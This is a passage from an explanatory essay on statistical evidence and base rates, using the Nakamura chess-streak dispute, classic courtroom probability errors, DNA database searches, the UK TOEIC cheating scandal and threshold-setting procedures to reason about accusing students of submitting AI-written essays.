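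The calculation correctly separates the probability of the streak from the probability of guilt, but its low probability of guilt depends almost entirely on the base rate. With Regan's online figure of 1 in 100, the same formula would give Nakamura a 26% probability of guilt, which 46 games against much weaker players don't justify. Regan's figure describes online players in general and probably overstates the risk for a famous professional with a lot to lose. The larger problem is that the factor of 35 assumes Kramnik chose those 46 games before Nakamura played them.

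Maharaj and colleagues mention a total of 3,500 games. Those contain 76 separate blocks of 46. If Nakamura had the same chance of winning throughout, the probability that at least one block contains exactly 45 wins is

1 − (1 − 0.0286)⁷⁶ ≈ 89%.

This leaves out perfect blocks and streaks that run across two blocks, so the probability of something at least as striking is higher. An honest Nakamura would very probably have such a streak somewhere. Even if a cheating Nakamura were certain to have one, finding it would multiply the odds of guilt by only about 1.1, not 35, so the probability of guilt stays close to the base rate, whichever base rate we use.

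Maharaj and colleagues rejected the cherry-picking objection by appealing to the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. The reason for stopping an experiment therefore usually doesn't matter. Nine heads followed by a tail are the same evidence whether the plan was to toss ten times or until the first tail. But Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited* correctly replies that the principle doesn't allow anyone to throw away data, and Nakamura's other games are data too. An analyst has to use all of them, give a good reason why he would have cheated only in these 46, or use the streak to form a hypothesis and test it on new games.

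The factor of 35 can be defended if the claim is that Nakamura cheated in exactly these 46 games, because his results in the other games are then equally probable whether or not the claim is true, and they cancel out. But before seeing the results, there was no reason to suspect this block more than the other 75. The prior probability of cheating in this particular block is therefore 1/76 of the probability of cheating in some block, which more than cancels the factor of 35.

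Kramnik objected that he had identified several streaks, not one. As Bayesian Spectacles explains in a second post, this doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who tosses a fair coin for long enough will also get several long runs of tails.

Chess.com asked the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal to examine Nakamura's full record and gave him the data. In *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2025), Rosenthal reports that Nakamura played 57,421 games on the site from 2014 to July 2024, and once won 116 in a row in a single day against opponents rated almost 1,500 points below him on average. Rosenthal uses coin flips to show that long streaks become more likely over many games. The probability of 12 heads in 12 flips is 1 in 4,096, but 69.8% of his simulations of 10,000 flips included a run of at least 12 heads.

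He estimated the chances of a win or a draw from the rating difference, using 293,047 games by seven top players. He also checked whether Nakamura had hot and cold spells. After allowing for ratings, he found almost no relation between performance in one game and the next, so he could treat the games as independent. He concluded that the streaks were well within what chance would produce. Kramnik dismissed the finding, as Chess.com reported in *Professor Finds Nakamura's Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*.

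Rosenthal's method can't detect a player who cheats all the time, because it tests only whether the streaks are surprising for someone with Nakamura's online rating. Cheating all the time would raise that rating, so the streaks would look normal. Nakamura's results in person, where cheating is much harder, are better evidence against constant cheating.

Regan tested the moves themselves, which are more direct evidence of engine use than the results. In *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?* (2023), Regan reports z-scores between 0.6 and 1.7 for the 46 games, all in the normal range. Nakamura then played six more games against his last opponent and lost two of them. Including those six lowers the z-scores to between −0.20 and 0.5, so much of this small excess came from where the streak was cut off. Nakamura played only slightly better than his rating predicted, while his opponents played more than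 200 points below theirs.

The title refers to Regan's own lucky streak. Over five days he solved the word puzzle Wordle in two, three, three, two and two guesses. Multiplying the probabilities gives odds of about 67,500 to 1 against. But the same scores in any of ten orders would have been just as impressive, which reduces the odds to 6,750 to 1, and he had played almost 500 games, so such a streak had many chances to occur. He would also have noticed other patterns, such as three very good days in a row. Nobody can list afterwards every pattern they would have noticed, so it is hard to calculate a precise trial factor for a streak noticed by accident.

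### Searching through essays

A teacher can make Kramnik's mistake with a student's essays. Suppose one essay cites a book that does not exist, so the teacher runs the essay through the detector from the earlier examples, whose flags have a likelihood ratio of 90.

Now suppose the teacher has no particular essay in mind and runs all 40 that the student has submitted. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 33% for an innocent student, as before, and 93% for a student who used AI for just one of the essays. Finding a flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.93/0.33, or about 2.8, as evidence that the student cheated at all. The detector's report on the flagged essay would look the same whether the teacher tested only that essay or all 40, so a panel has to ask how the teacher came to test it.

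When a university scans one essay from each of thousands of students, the detector has only one chance to flag each student, so the likelihood ratio for each flag is still 90. Nothing else singles out the flagged students, however, so the prior is the base rate among everyone scanned. If that is 1%, a flagged student is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. But if half of all essays that cite an invented book are AI-written, a flag on one of those is almost certainly right. Whether a panel should also correct for the number of students scanned is a question courts have faced with DNA databases.

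The earlier suspicion has to come from something the detector does not measure. A teacher who suspects an essay because its prose is smooth and generic may be reacting to the same features as the detector, just as a surprising win and a high engine match can both come from the player having a good day. An invented reference is better evidence because it does not result from a person's writing style.

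When a scan flags an essay, testing other work by the same student can show whether the flag was due to chance. The university should choose that work before seeing any scores, and count the results that favour the student. But testing more essays will not help a student whose normal style resembles AI writing, for the same reason that more games will not clear a young player whose rating is out of date.

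## What DNA databases and past trials teach

Criminal courts had to deal with base rates and database searches long before anyone tried to detect AI use. In several well-known trials, an expert gave the jury a tiny probability that seemed to rule out innocence but was not the probability that the defendant was innocent.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The **prosecutor's fallacy**, which Thompson and Schumann described in 1987, confuses the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example in which blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, as it would match 5% of unrelated people. If the other evidence made it only 1% probable that the blood was the defendant's, the match raises that probability to 17% by Bayes' rule. The fallacy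 is to conclude that it is 95%. Reading a detector's 1% false positive rate as 99% certainty of guilt is the same mistake.

In a town of 10,000 people where about 500 would match the blood by chance, a match makes the defendant about 20 times as likely to be the source as before. A defence lawyer commits a fallacy by calling the match worthless because about 500 other people would match too. The probability that the defendant is the source is about 0.2% if everyone in town was equally likely beforehand, but 17% if other evidence had already narrowed the suspects to 100 people. A student's representative would make the same mistake by arguing that a flag means nothing because the detector wrongly flags 500 other essays a year.

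### Collins and Clark

After a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964, prosecutors charged Janet and Malcolm Collins, a couple who fitted an unusual description. At the trial, the prosecutor asked a college mathematician to assume these probabilities:

- black man with a beard: 1 in 10
- man with a moustache: 1 in 4
- white woman with blond hair: 1 in 3
- woman with a ponytail: 1 in 10
- interracial couple in a car: 1 in 1,000
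- couple driving a yellow convertible: 1 in 10

Multiplied together, they give 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted the couple, and the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the features are independent, and these were not. If every man with a beard also had a moustache, the moustache would add no information and the result would be 1 in 3 million. Two of the other features already imply that the couple was interracial, so the list counts that twice. Nobody had reliably measured the individual probabilities either.

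Even if correct, the figure of 1 in 12 million would have been the probability that a random couple fit the description, not the probability that this couple were innocent. If the odds of their guilt without the description were 1 to 6 million, the match would raise the probability of guilt to only about 67%.

The British case of Sally Clark involved both errors. Her two baby sons died within weeks of birth, one in 1996 and the other in 1998. At her trial for murder, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that a baby in a family like hers had a 1 in 8,543 chance of dying of sudden infant death syndrome. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The jury convicted Clark, but an appeal court eventually overturned the verdict.

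Squaring the probability of one death assumes that a first death doesn't change the risk of a second, but brothers share genes and a home. If a first death made a second ten times as likely, the probability of both would be about 1 in 7.3 million. Squaring a detector's false positive rate to get the probability of two false flags on the same student wrongly assumes independence, as Meadow did.

The jury also needed to compare how often families lose two babies naturally with how often a parent kills two. Both babies would be dead under either explanation, so the deaths alone could not favour one over the other. Suppose, for illustration, that such a double murder happens in one family in 500 million. Natural deaths would then be about seven times as likely as murder, even if Meadow's figure of 1 in 73 million were right.

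### The dispute about database searches

A forensic DNA profile records the lengths of DNA fragments at several places on the genome, called loci. A laboratory looks up how common each length is in reference samples and multiplies the frequencies. Geneticists choose loci that are close to independent, unlike the features in *Collins*. The product is the random match probability, p, which is the probability that an unrelated person picked at random has the same profile. Since the true source is practically certain to match, the likelihood ratio for a match is 1/p.

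Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, distinguish two ways the police can find a match. In a "confirmation case", other evidence already points to a suspect, and the police test that person's DNA. In a "trawl case", they have no suspect until they compare the crime sample with a whole database. Statisticians largely agree on how to treat a match in a confirmation case, but have argued for decades about trawl cases.

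The US National Research Council (NRC) addressed the problem twice. Its 1992 report recommended using a database match only as grounds for a second test at different loci, and telling the jury only the second result. This resembles the physicists' advice to check a surprising result on new data. However, a degraded DNA sample may not have enough loci left for a second test.

The National Academies' 1996 report instead recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles searched. Its chapter *Statistical Issues* explains the reasoning with coins. If we toss 20 fair coins, the chance that all of them land heads is about one in a million, so getting 20 heads on a single try would be evidence that the coins are biased. But if we repeat the experiment enough times, we will probably get 20 heads even with fair coins. In the same way, a match probability of one in a million becomes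 one in a thousand after a search of 1,000 profiles.

Balding and Donnelly had argued the opposite in 1996, and Donnelly and Friedman developed the argument. A profile's rarity does not depend on how many people the police test, and each person who does not match is ruled out as a suspect. A single match is therefore slightly stronger evidence after a database search than it would be if the police had tested only that person. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* illustrates this with three people, one of whom must be the source. Each starts with a 1/3 probability of being the source. If one of them does not match, the probability for each of the other two rises to 1/2 before anyone looks at their DNA.

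Donnelly and Friedman also replace the NRC's coin example with one in which somebody drops a biased coin into a piggy bank. A tester takes out a handful of coins and tosses each one 20 times. One coin lands heads every time, and the rest land heads about half the time. The ordinary results from the other coins make it more likely that the tester has found the biased one.

The NRC's rule also fails when the database is very large. If the database contains everybody who could have committed the crime and only one person matches, that person must be the source unless the laboratory made a mistake. The NRC conceded that such a search would settle the matter, yet its rule would treat the match as the weakest of all.

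### John Puckett

In 1972, somebody murdered Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, in her San Francisco apartment. Three decades later, the police compared DNA from the case with 338,000 profiles in California's offender database. The only match was John Puckett, a man of about 70 with convictions for rape. *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (Washington Monthly, 2010) reports that the laboratory could clearly read only five and a half of the usual 13 loci because the sample was so degraded, and that no other physical evidence connected Puckett to the murder.

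At the 2008 trial, the jurors heard that the match probability was 1 in 1.1 million. The defence wanted to present the NRC's calculation, 338,000 / 1.1 million = 0.31, or about 1 in 3. The judge called that figure "essentially irrelevant" and did not let the jurors learn that a database search had led the police to Puckett. During deliberations, they sent a note asking how he had become a suspect. *Guilt by the Numbers* (Humes, 2009) reports that the judge then offered to tell them about the 1 in 3 figure if both sides agreed, but the lawyers could not agree on the wording. The jury convicted Puckett, who received a life sentence. One juror later said that the 1 in 3 figure would have "changed a lot of things".

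Neither number is the probability that Puckett was innocent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *DNA Matches and Statistics*, a law blog post, criticises the Los Angeles Times for describing the 1 in 3 as the probability that the search had hit upon an innocent person. By that reasoning, a database of 2.2 million profiles would give a probability of 200%. The 1 in 3, more precisely 0.31, is the expected number of chance matches if the murderer is not in the database. The probability of at least one such match is 26.5%. If Puckett had confessed in a letter, the case against him would have been much stronger, but neither figure would have changed.

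To calculate the probability that Puckett was the source, we also need to know how many other people could have been. Suppose there were 5 million possible culprits, all equally likely before the DNA evidence. *Probability and evidence* (Mortera and Dawid, 2008) describes a smaller version of this, the "island problem", in which the police arrest a random inhabitant of an isolated island after a murder and find that this person matches the crime trace.

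If Puckett was the source, he was certain to match. If one of the other 4,999,999 people was, he had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. Had the police tested only Puckett, the odds that he was the source would therefore be 1 to 4,999,999 / 1.1 million, or 1 to 4.55, and the probability would be

1 / (1 + 4.55) ≈ 18%.

The search also cleared the other 337,999 people in the database, which leaves 4,662,000 alternatives. The odds become 1 to 4,662,000 / 1.1 million, or 1 to 4.24, and the probability is

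1 / (1 + 4.24) ≈ 19%.

So searching the database made the case against Puckett very slightly stronger, but on the DNA alone he was still probably not the source. The prosecutor told the jury that California had about nine million men in 1972, so only eight or nine of them would have had the profile, and Puckett was one. By his figures, if all nine million had been equally likely suspects, the probability that Puckett was the source would have been only about 11%.

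The assumption that everyone was equally likely to be the murderer matters far more than the search does. The database held people convicted of sexual and violent crimes. If each of them was ten times as likely as anyone else to be the murderer, the probability that Puckett was guilty rises to 58% without the search and 70% with it. But a jury that used Puckett's record to raise his prior probability could not also count his convictions as separate evidence.

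### Two questions with the same answer

The NRC's calculation is correct for the hypothesis that *someone* in the database was the source. *False positives*, a post on the statistics blog *Probably?*, gives the likelihood ratio for this hypothesis as about 3.25 (1.1 million divided by 338,000). For the hypothesis that *Puckett* was the source, Donnelly and Friedman's formula multiplies the usual ratio of 1.1 million by 1 + D/N, where D is the number of people the search cleared and N is the number of possible culprits outside the database. The result is 1.18 million.

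| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puckett was the source | 1 to 5 million | 1.18 million | 1 to 4.24 (19%) |
| Someone in the database was the source | 1 to 13.8 | 3.25 | 1 to 4.24 (19%) |

Once everyone else in the database has failed to match, the two hypotheses are equivalent, so their posterior odds must be equal. *Forensic identification* (2012) attributes considerable confusion in this debate to such competing propositions, each with its own likelihood ratio.

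The search leads to an error only if somebody combines numbers from different rows. A jury that used the ratio of 3.25 and still treated Puckett as one of 5 million suspects would count the search against the prosecution twice. His low prior already reflects the lack of any evidence pointing to him before the match. If a witness had picked him out beforehand and made the odds 1 to 9, the same match would have raised them to more than 120,000 to 1.

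Humes describes a letter in which 25 statisticians told the California Supreme Court that courts must take a database search into account. Both sides of the dispute can accept that, since using a low prior probability is one way of doing so. In *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, Kaye (2008) reports that appellate courts in California and the District of Columbia had allowed juries to hear the unadjusted match probability. Kaye agrees with the outcome but criticises the courts for avoiding the statistical argument.

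The judge in Puckett's case had a reasonable argument for excluding the 1 in 3 figure, because jurors could easily have mistaken it for the probability that he was innocent. Hiding the database search from them is much harder to defend. Jurors normally assume that the police had some reason to suspect a defendant, so they would have started with far too high a prior probability of guilt. A misconduct panel is in the same position if it sees one flagged essay and isn't told that the university scanned everyone's.

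### Where the analogy with AI use fails

Exactly one person left the crime sample, so clearing one suspect raises the probability that each of the others left it. But any number of students may have used AI, including none, so when a detector clears one student, the others do not become more likely to have used it.

Other students' results can weaken the case against a flagged student, because they help show how common AI use is. Suppose a university checks 1,000 students with a detector that flags 1% of innocent essays and 90% of guilty ones. If it flags 100 students, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a base rate of about 10%, and 91% of the flags are correct. If it flags only 12, when about ten false flags are expected, the estimated base rate is 0.2% and only about 17% of the flags are correct. The students who pass therefore make it less likely that the remaining flags are correct, whereas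 in Puckett's case the people who did not match made him a slightly more likely source.

This also means that once a panel has used the base rate among the scanned students as its prior, it should not then divide the likelihood ratio by the number of students to correct for how many were scanned.

Chance matches are also much rarer in DNA searches than false flags are in AI detection. Pollanen argues that much of the disagreement about databases disappears once we distinguish searches where false matches are very rare from screening where they are common. A full profile may have a match probability of one in many billions, so even a search of millions of people will hardly ever produce a chance match. The expected number of chance matches for Puckett's partial profile was 0.31, whereas an AI detector can produce hundreds of false flags a year at a large university.

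The most important difference is where the error rates come from. A laboratory can calculate a match probability of one in a billion without testing a billion people because it has a population model. It measures how common each fragment length is and multiplies those frequencies. Most of the loci have no known function, so they should be unrelated to a person's job or behaviour. The NRC found that reference samples from blood banks, paternity tests and criminal records gave similar estimates.

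Nobody has a comparable model for AI detectors. Their false positive rates come only from counting errors on control texts and can vary greatly between kinds of writing.

Washington Monthly reports that a search of Arizona's 65,000 DNA profiles found 122 pairs that agreed at nine or more loci, although the chance of two people doing so was supposedly about 1 in 750 million. That many matches is consistent with that figure. The profiles form about 2.1 billion pairs, so we should expect about three matches at any particular nine loci, and the search counted a match at any of the 715 possible sets of nine loci from 13. Chance matches with a named suspect do occur, though. In 2004, a six-locus match led Chicago detectives to a woman who had been in jail at the time of the burglaries.

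### The voice test that accused 33,663 test-takers

The British government's response to cheating in English tests is closer to AI detection than any DNA case is. The government relied on software with an uncertain error rate, and an unknown number of the people the software checked were guilty.

In February 2014 the BBC showed organised fraud at centres offering the TOEIC, an English test that foreign students could take to qualify for a visa. Fluent speakers took the speaking test in place of the real candidates. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the test's American owner, then ran voice recognition software on its recordings. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. Two trained listeners checked each flagged test and confirmed 33,735, but had at least some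 doubt about the other 24,729.

ETS finally classed the tests taken in the UK as follows:

| Result | Tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | The Home Office revoked visas where it could identify the person |
| Questionable | 22,476 | A candidate who wanted to extend a visa had to take a new test and attend an interview |
| Released | 2,222 | ETS accepted the result |

ETS had never used voice recognition on this test, and it ran no pilot or control group, so it had no equivalent of control texts. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, revoked visas for two years before it asked an expert how often the method was wrong.

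The experts disagreed widely. In 2015 the National Union of Students hired an expert who said that the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's expert estimated in 2016 that substantially fewer than 1% of people had been victims of a false match. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot with another ETS test and reasoned that the listeners would have removed most of the errors. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

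The 2% is hard to reconcile with the listeners' results. If it means that the software flagged 2% of honest tests, at most about 1,330 of the 66,471 tests could have been falsely flagged. Yet the listeners had doubts about 24,729. Either they gave the benefit of the doubt to more than 23,000 cheats, or the software was wrong far more often on this test than in the pilot. The software may also have influenced the listeners, since it had already flagged every test they checked.

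ETS also reclassified some results to fit the pattern at the test centre, and ended up with 462 more invalid tests than its listeners had confirmed. Using a group's base rate against one of its members is dangerous because it can penalise that person for what others did. An honest candidate at a corrupt centre could have received an invalid result this way.

The National Audit Office concluded that there had been cheating on a large scale. Most of the people with invalid results had very high marks, and many of the invalid tests came from centres whose organisers were later convicted. But it also found that about 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored too low to qualify for study, which is hard to explain if a fluent speaker took the test for them.

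By the end of March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, about 2,500 of them by force, though some may have left for unrelated reasons. In 2016 a court found the evidence narrowly sufficient, so candidates had to prove their innocence. Some could appeal only from abroad until the courts ruled in December 2017 that such appeals gave them too little protection.

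People with invalid or questionable results won about 3,600 first-tier appeals, and the Home Office won about 5,600. Many people won on human rights grounds such as family life, so these figures do not mean that 40% of the accusations were false. The Home Office analysed the reasons for only its first 385 defeats. In 17% of them, candidates had proved that they did not cheat, and in another 57% the cheating was not proven. Nobody knows how many innocent people the Home Office accused, but even an error rate of 1% would mean about 340.

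### Why experts report likelihood ratios

Forensic experts try to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy by leaving conclusions about guilt to the judge or jury. The expert reports a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than another. *Calculating the posterior odds from a single-match DNA database search* (2019) describes this as the prevailing view in the field, because an expert can derive the ratio from measurements that do not depend on the case.

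The prior depends on the other evidence in the case, such as witnesses, alibis and motives, which a DNA analyst has no special ability to judge. If an expert included this evidence in the prior, the jury could easily count it twice. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* shows how much the prior can matter. With a likelihood ratio of one million, the probability that the suspect is the source is 9% if the prior odds are 1 to 10 million, 50% if they are 1 to 1 million, and 99% if they are 1 to 10,000. The NRC suggested showing juries such a range instead of choosing one prior for them.

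An expert who gives a likelihood ratio must also state which hypotheses it compares. A DNA analyst may be able to help establish whether blood came from a suspect, but not what the suspect did. Similarly, a detector's report cannot show that a student broke a rule.

Donnelly and Friedman note that likelihood ratios tend to confuse jurors, and a misconduct panel would probably need an explanation too. For the detector in the earlier examples, the report could read: "This result is about 90 times as probable for an AI-written essay as for a human-written one, based on tests with essays of this kind and length."

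The percentages that AI detectors give are not likelihood ratios, because even a well-calibrated score includes a prior, the share of AI texts in the collection that the company used for calibration. If half of that collection was AI-written, a score of 98% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, the same ratio gives a 33% probability that the essay is AI-written. A panel can make this correction only if the company discloses the share of AI texts in its collection.

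Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, doubts that current detectors would meet the standard for expert evidence in American federal courts, where judges consider a method's known or potential error rate. One of his reasons is that detectors have a high false positive rate for non-native writers. The best current detectors may not have this problem, but an expert would still have to show the detector's error rate for writing like the defendant's.

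## Setting the threshold for an accusation

A university that knows its detector's error rates must still decide what score is high enough for an accusation. A lower threshold catches more guilty students but also flags more innocent ones, and Schnell notes that moving it can only trade one kind of error for the other. A university can set the threshold to limit the chance of even one false flag, the share of flags that are false, or the combined harm from false accusations and missed offences. In the examples below, the university checks 100,000 essays, each by a different student, and 10,000 of them break the rules.

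### Limiting the chance of any false flag

Suppose the university wants at most a 5% chance of flagging even one innocent student. Bonferroni's correction divides that allowance equally among the N tests:

α = 0.05 / N.

This works because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual error probabilities, however the errors are related. For 90,000 innocent essays, α must be about 1 in 1.8 million. Since the university does not know how many essays are innocent, it would have to divide by all 100,000, which gives 1 in 2 million. Even Pangram's claimed rate of 1 in 25,000 is 80 times too high.

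A university could raise its threshold until α was low enough, but it would need an enormous number of control texts to know where that threshold was. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, use a standard formula that turns a detector's score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of n control texts:

p = (1 + number of control texts that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. The extra 1 counts the essay itself. If a human wrote the essay and it comes from the same kind of source as the control texts, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 texts. The chance that the essay's p-value is 1% or lower is therefore at most 1%.

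With n control texts, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an essay gets when it outscores all of them. A threshold of 1% therefore needs at least 99 control texts, and a threshold of 1 in 1.8 million needs about 1.8 million. With the 80,000 human documents that *IdeaLens* used, the p-value cannot go below 1 in 80,001. *IdeaLens* applied a stricter standard and set a threshold only where at least 25 control texts were expected to exceed it, which limited it to false positive rates of 0.03% or more. By that standard, the university in the example would need 45 million old essays to use a threshold of 1 in 1.8 million.

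Bonferroni's correction is more practical for small groups. A teacher with 30 essays needs an α of 1 in 600, which is achievable with 599 control texts. But if every teacher in the university did the same, the 90,000 innocent essays would produce about 150 false flags, even though the risk of a false flag in each class stayed below 5%. The mathematics does not determine whether the 5% limit should apply to a class, a university or one student's whole degree.

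### Limiting the share of false flags

A university may be willing to accept some false flags if nearly all its flags are correct. In 1995 the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg published a procedure that keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, below a chosen target q. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the p-value at rank r with the limit

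r × q / N.

The procedure finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, then flags that essay and every essay with a lower p-value. The table shows ten essays with a target of 5%. The p-values could come from a comparison with 999 control texts.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
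| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.110 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.240 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.460 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.630 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.050 | No |

The fourth essay is the last with a p-value within its limit, so the procedure flags the first four, including the third, whose p-value was over its own limit. Bonferroni's correction would flag only the two essays with p-values at or below 0.005. An uncorrected threshold of 5% would flag five.

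The limits come from estimating how many flags are false. If the university flags every essay with a p-value of t or lower, it should expect at most N × t false flags among the N essays. If it flags r essays in total, the false share is at most about N × t / r. This stays within q as long as t is no higher than r × q / N.

For the 100,000 essays, suppose the detector still catches 90% of guilty students at the threshold the procedure chooses. With a target of 5%, α is about 0.47%, and the university flags about 9,000 guilty students and 424 innocent ones. The false share is therefore 4.5%, which is the target multiplied by the share of innocent cases. *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) states this guarantee for independent p-values. If only 1% of the students were guilty, the procedure would lower α to about 0.047% without needing the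 base rate as an input, and the university would flag 900 guilty students and 47 innocent ones.

The 5% limit on the share of false flags is an average over all the flags in a batch and over all the batches the university might have received, so it doesn't guarantee that an individual student's flag has at most a 5% chance of being false. The flags with the highest p-values are less reliable than the rest. If nobody in a batch cheated, every flag is false, and the procedure still has up to a 5% chance of flagging at least one student.

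Whether the procedure flags a student also depends on the other students. If the two lowest p-values in the table had been 0.3 and 0.5, it would have flagged nobody, including the students at 0.017 and 0.019, whose essays would have been the same. This dependence has the same justification as using a base rate, though it may seem unfair. That justification is much better suited to deciding which essays to examine than to deciding which students to punish.

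The guarantee can also fail when p-values depend on each other, as conformal p-values always do because they share a set of control texts. *Almost Controlled* (2026) explains that the procedure is still safe for ordinary conformal p-values, but proves that the false discovery rate can exceed its target when researchers reweight the control texts to resemble a different population. A university that borrowed control texts from elsewhere and reweighted them to match its own students could have this problem. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) proves that the procedure can also fail for correlated tests that count surprising results in either direction. A detector's test counts only one direction, so that proof does not apply directly, but it is a reason not to assume the guarantee holds.

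A stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, works however the test results depend on one another. It divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, where N is the number of essays. For 100,000 essays that sum is about 12, so a target of 5% becomes about 0.4%. The correction would flag only the first essay in the table.

Universities should also check which errors a guarantee covers. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, 2026) presents methods for controlling false discoveries in AI detection and mentions the danger of false accusations. But the "discoveries" are texts that the method passes as human, so the guarantee limits how many AI texts it lets through. In a test with texts from GPT-4o and a 20% target, the most powerful of Liu's three methods passed 82.5% of human texts. A university that accused the writers of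 all the remaining texts would accuse 17.5% of honest writers, and the guarantee would still hold.

### Weighing false accusations against missed offences

Suppose that a false accusation is C times as bad as a missed offence, and that P is the probability that a student is guilty. The expected cost of accusing the student is C × (1 − P), and the expected cost of not accusing is P. Accusing is the better choice when P is larger, which means

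P > C / (C + 1).

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read this as C = 10, a university should accuse a student only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 90.9%. The detector from the earlier examples, with an α of 1% and a β of 90%, just reaches that level at a base rate of 10%, where it flags 9,000 guilty and 900 innocent students.

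The table shows the highest α that the rule allows for other values of C, if the detector always catches 90% of guilty students.

| C | Probability of guilt needed | Highest α | Innocent students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 9,000 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1% | 900 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 9 |

The top row matches the balance of probabilities. That standard makes sense only if punishing an innocent student is no worse than missing a guilty one, and few teachers would say they believe that.

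Under Blackstone's ratio, punishing one innocent person is as bad as letting ten guilty people escape, but the ratio does not determine how many errors of each kind will happen. In the example, the detector misses 1,000 guilty students and flags 900 innocent ones, so only about one guilty student escapes for each innocent one flagged. Someone who took Blackstone to mean that ten guilty people should actually escape for each innocent person punished would want a much stricter test.

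### The ratio or the number of people

The main argument for using the ratio is that it depends on the evidence against each student. If 90.9% is enough to accuse one student, the number of other students at the university doesn't seem to be a reason to require more. A limit on the total number of false accusations would require stronger evidence at a large university than at a small one, and the large university could avoid this by splitting into ten colleges, each with its own limit.

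Those who care more about the number of errors can reply that 900 innocent people are harmed, and that catching 9,000 guilty students does not undo that harm. The university also chose to scan everyone. If it had investigated only students already under suspicion, most of the 900 would never have come to its attention, so it bears some responsibility for the number of errors its scanning produces.

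The ratio also allows the university to flag a larger share of innocent students when cheating is more common. With C = 10 and a detection rate of 90%, the highest α it allows is 0.09% if 1% of students are guilty, 1% if 10% are, and 9% if half are. At a base rate of 50%, the university could flag 4,500 innocent students and still satisfy the rule. An honest student's risk would be 100 times as high as at a base rate of 1%, only because more of the other students cheated.

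It seems best to use the ratio to decide whether the evidence against a student is strong enough, and to set a separate limit on each honest student's risk of being falsely flagged. This limit does not depend on the size of the university or on how many other students cheat. If an honest student should have at most a 1% chance of a false flag over forty essays, and errors are independent, α can be at most 0.025%. The university would then expect about 23 false flags among its 90,000 innocent essays.

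The number of people checked does affect the ratio when the number of guilty people is fixed. Pollanen uses this to calculate how many people a system can screen before its alerts stop being credible. Suppose that 50 students bought AI-written essays from one website and a test would catch 45 of them. With C = 10, the university can accept 4.5 false flags on average. If α is 0.1%, it can check 4,500 innocent students, and checking more would make the average flag too weak for an accusation.

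### What a stricter threshold costs

The tables above keep the detection rate at 90%, but it actually falls as the threshold rises, and how quickly depends on the detector. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, lowered the permitted false positive rate from 20% to 0.5% on a large collection of texts. The share of AI texts caught fell from 91% to 70% for the open detector Binoculars, and from 68% to 3% for a cruder detector based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the words are.

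Newer detectors lose less sensitivity as the threshold gets stricter. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) trained a detector on images of passages from scientific papers and set its thresholds with about 350,000 human passages. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 93% of ordinary prose and 92% of mathematical proofs written by the leading language models. At 0.01%, it still caught more than 82% of passages, and at 0.001%, more than 80% of prose and 67% of proofs. The figures at 0.001% are less certain because only three or four of the human passages would score above that threshold.

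If the detector worked equally well on essays, the stricter threshold would have these effects on our 100,000:

| False positive rate | Innocent students flagged | Guilty students flagged | Guilty students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,300 | 700 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Raising the threshold spares 89 innocent students but lets up to 1,300 more guilty ones escape, or up to about 15 for each innocent student spared. That is too many by Blackstone's ratio of 10, but acceptable to someone who thinks a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a missed offence.

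The same figures show that a score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than the average flag. At the looser threshold, 99% of all flags are correct. But the students flagged only at that threshold include at most 1,300 who are guilty and 89 who are innocent, so at most about 94% of them are guilty. At a base rate of 1%, 90% of all flags are correct, but at most 57% of these borderline students are guilty. A university should therefore apply the cost rule to the probability of guilt at the student's own score. If it uses only the average, it will accuse some students on evidence that is too weak.

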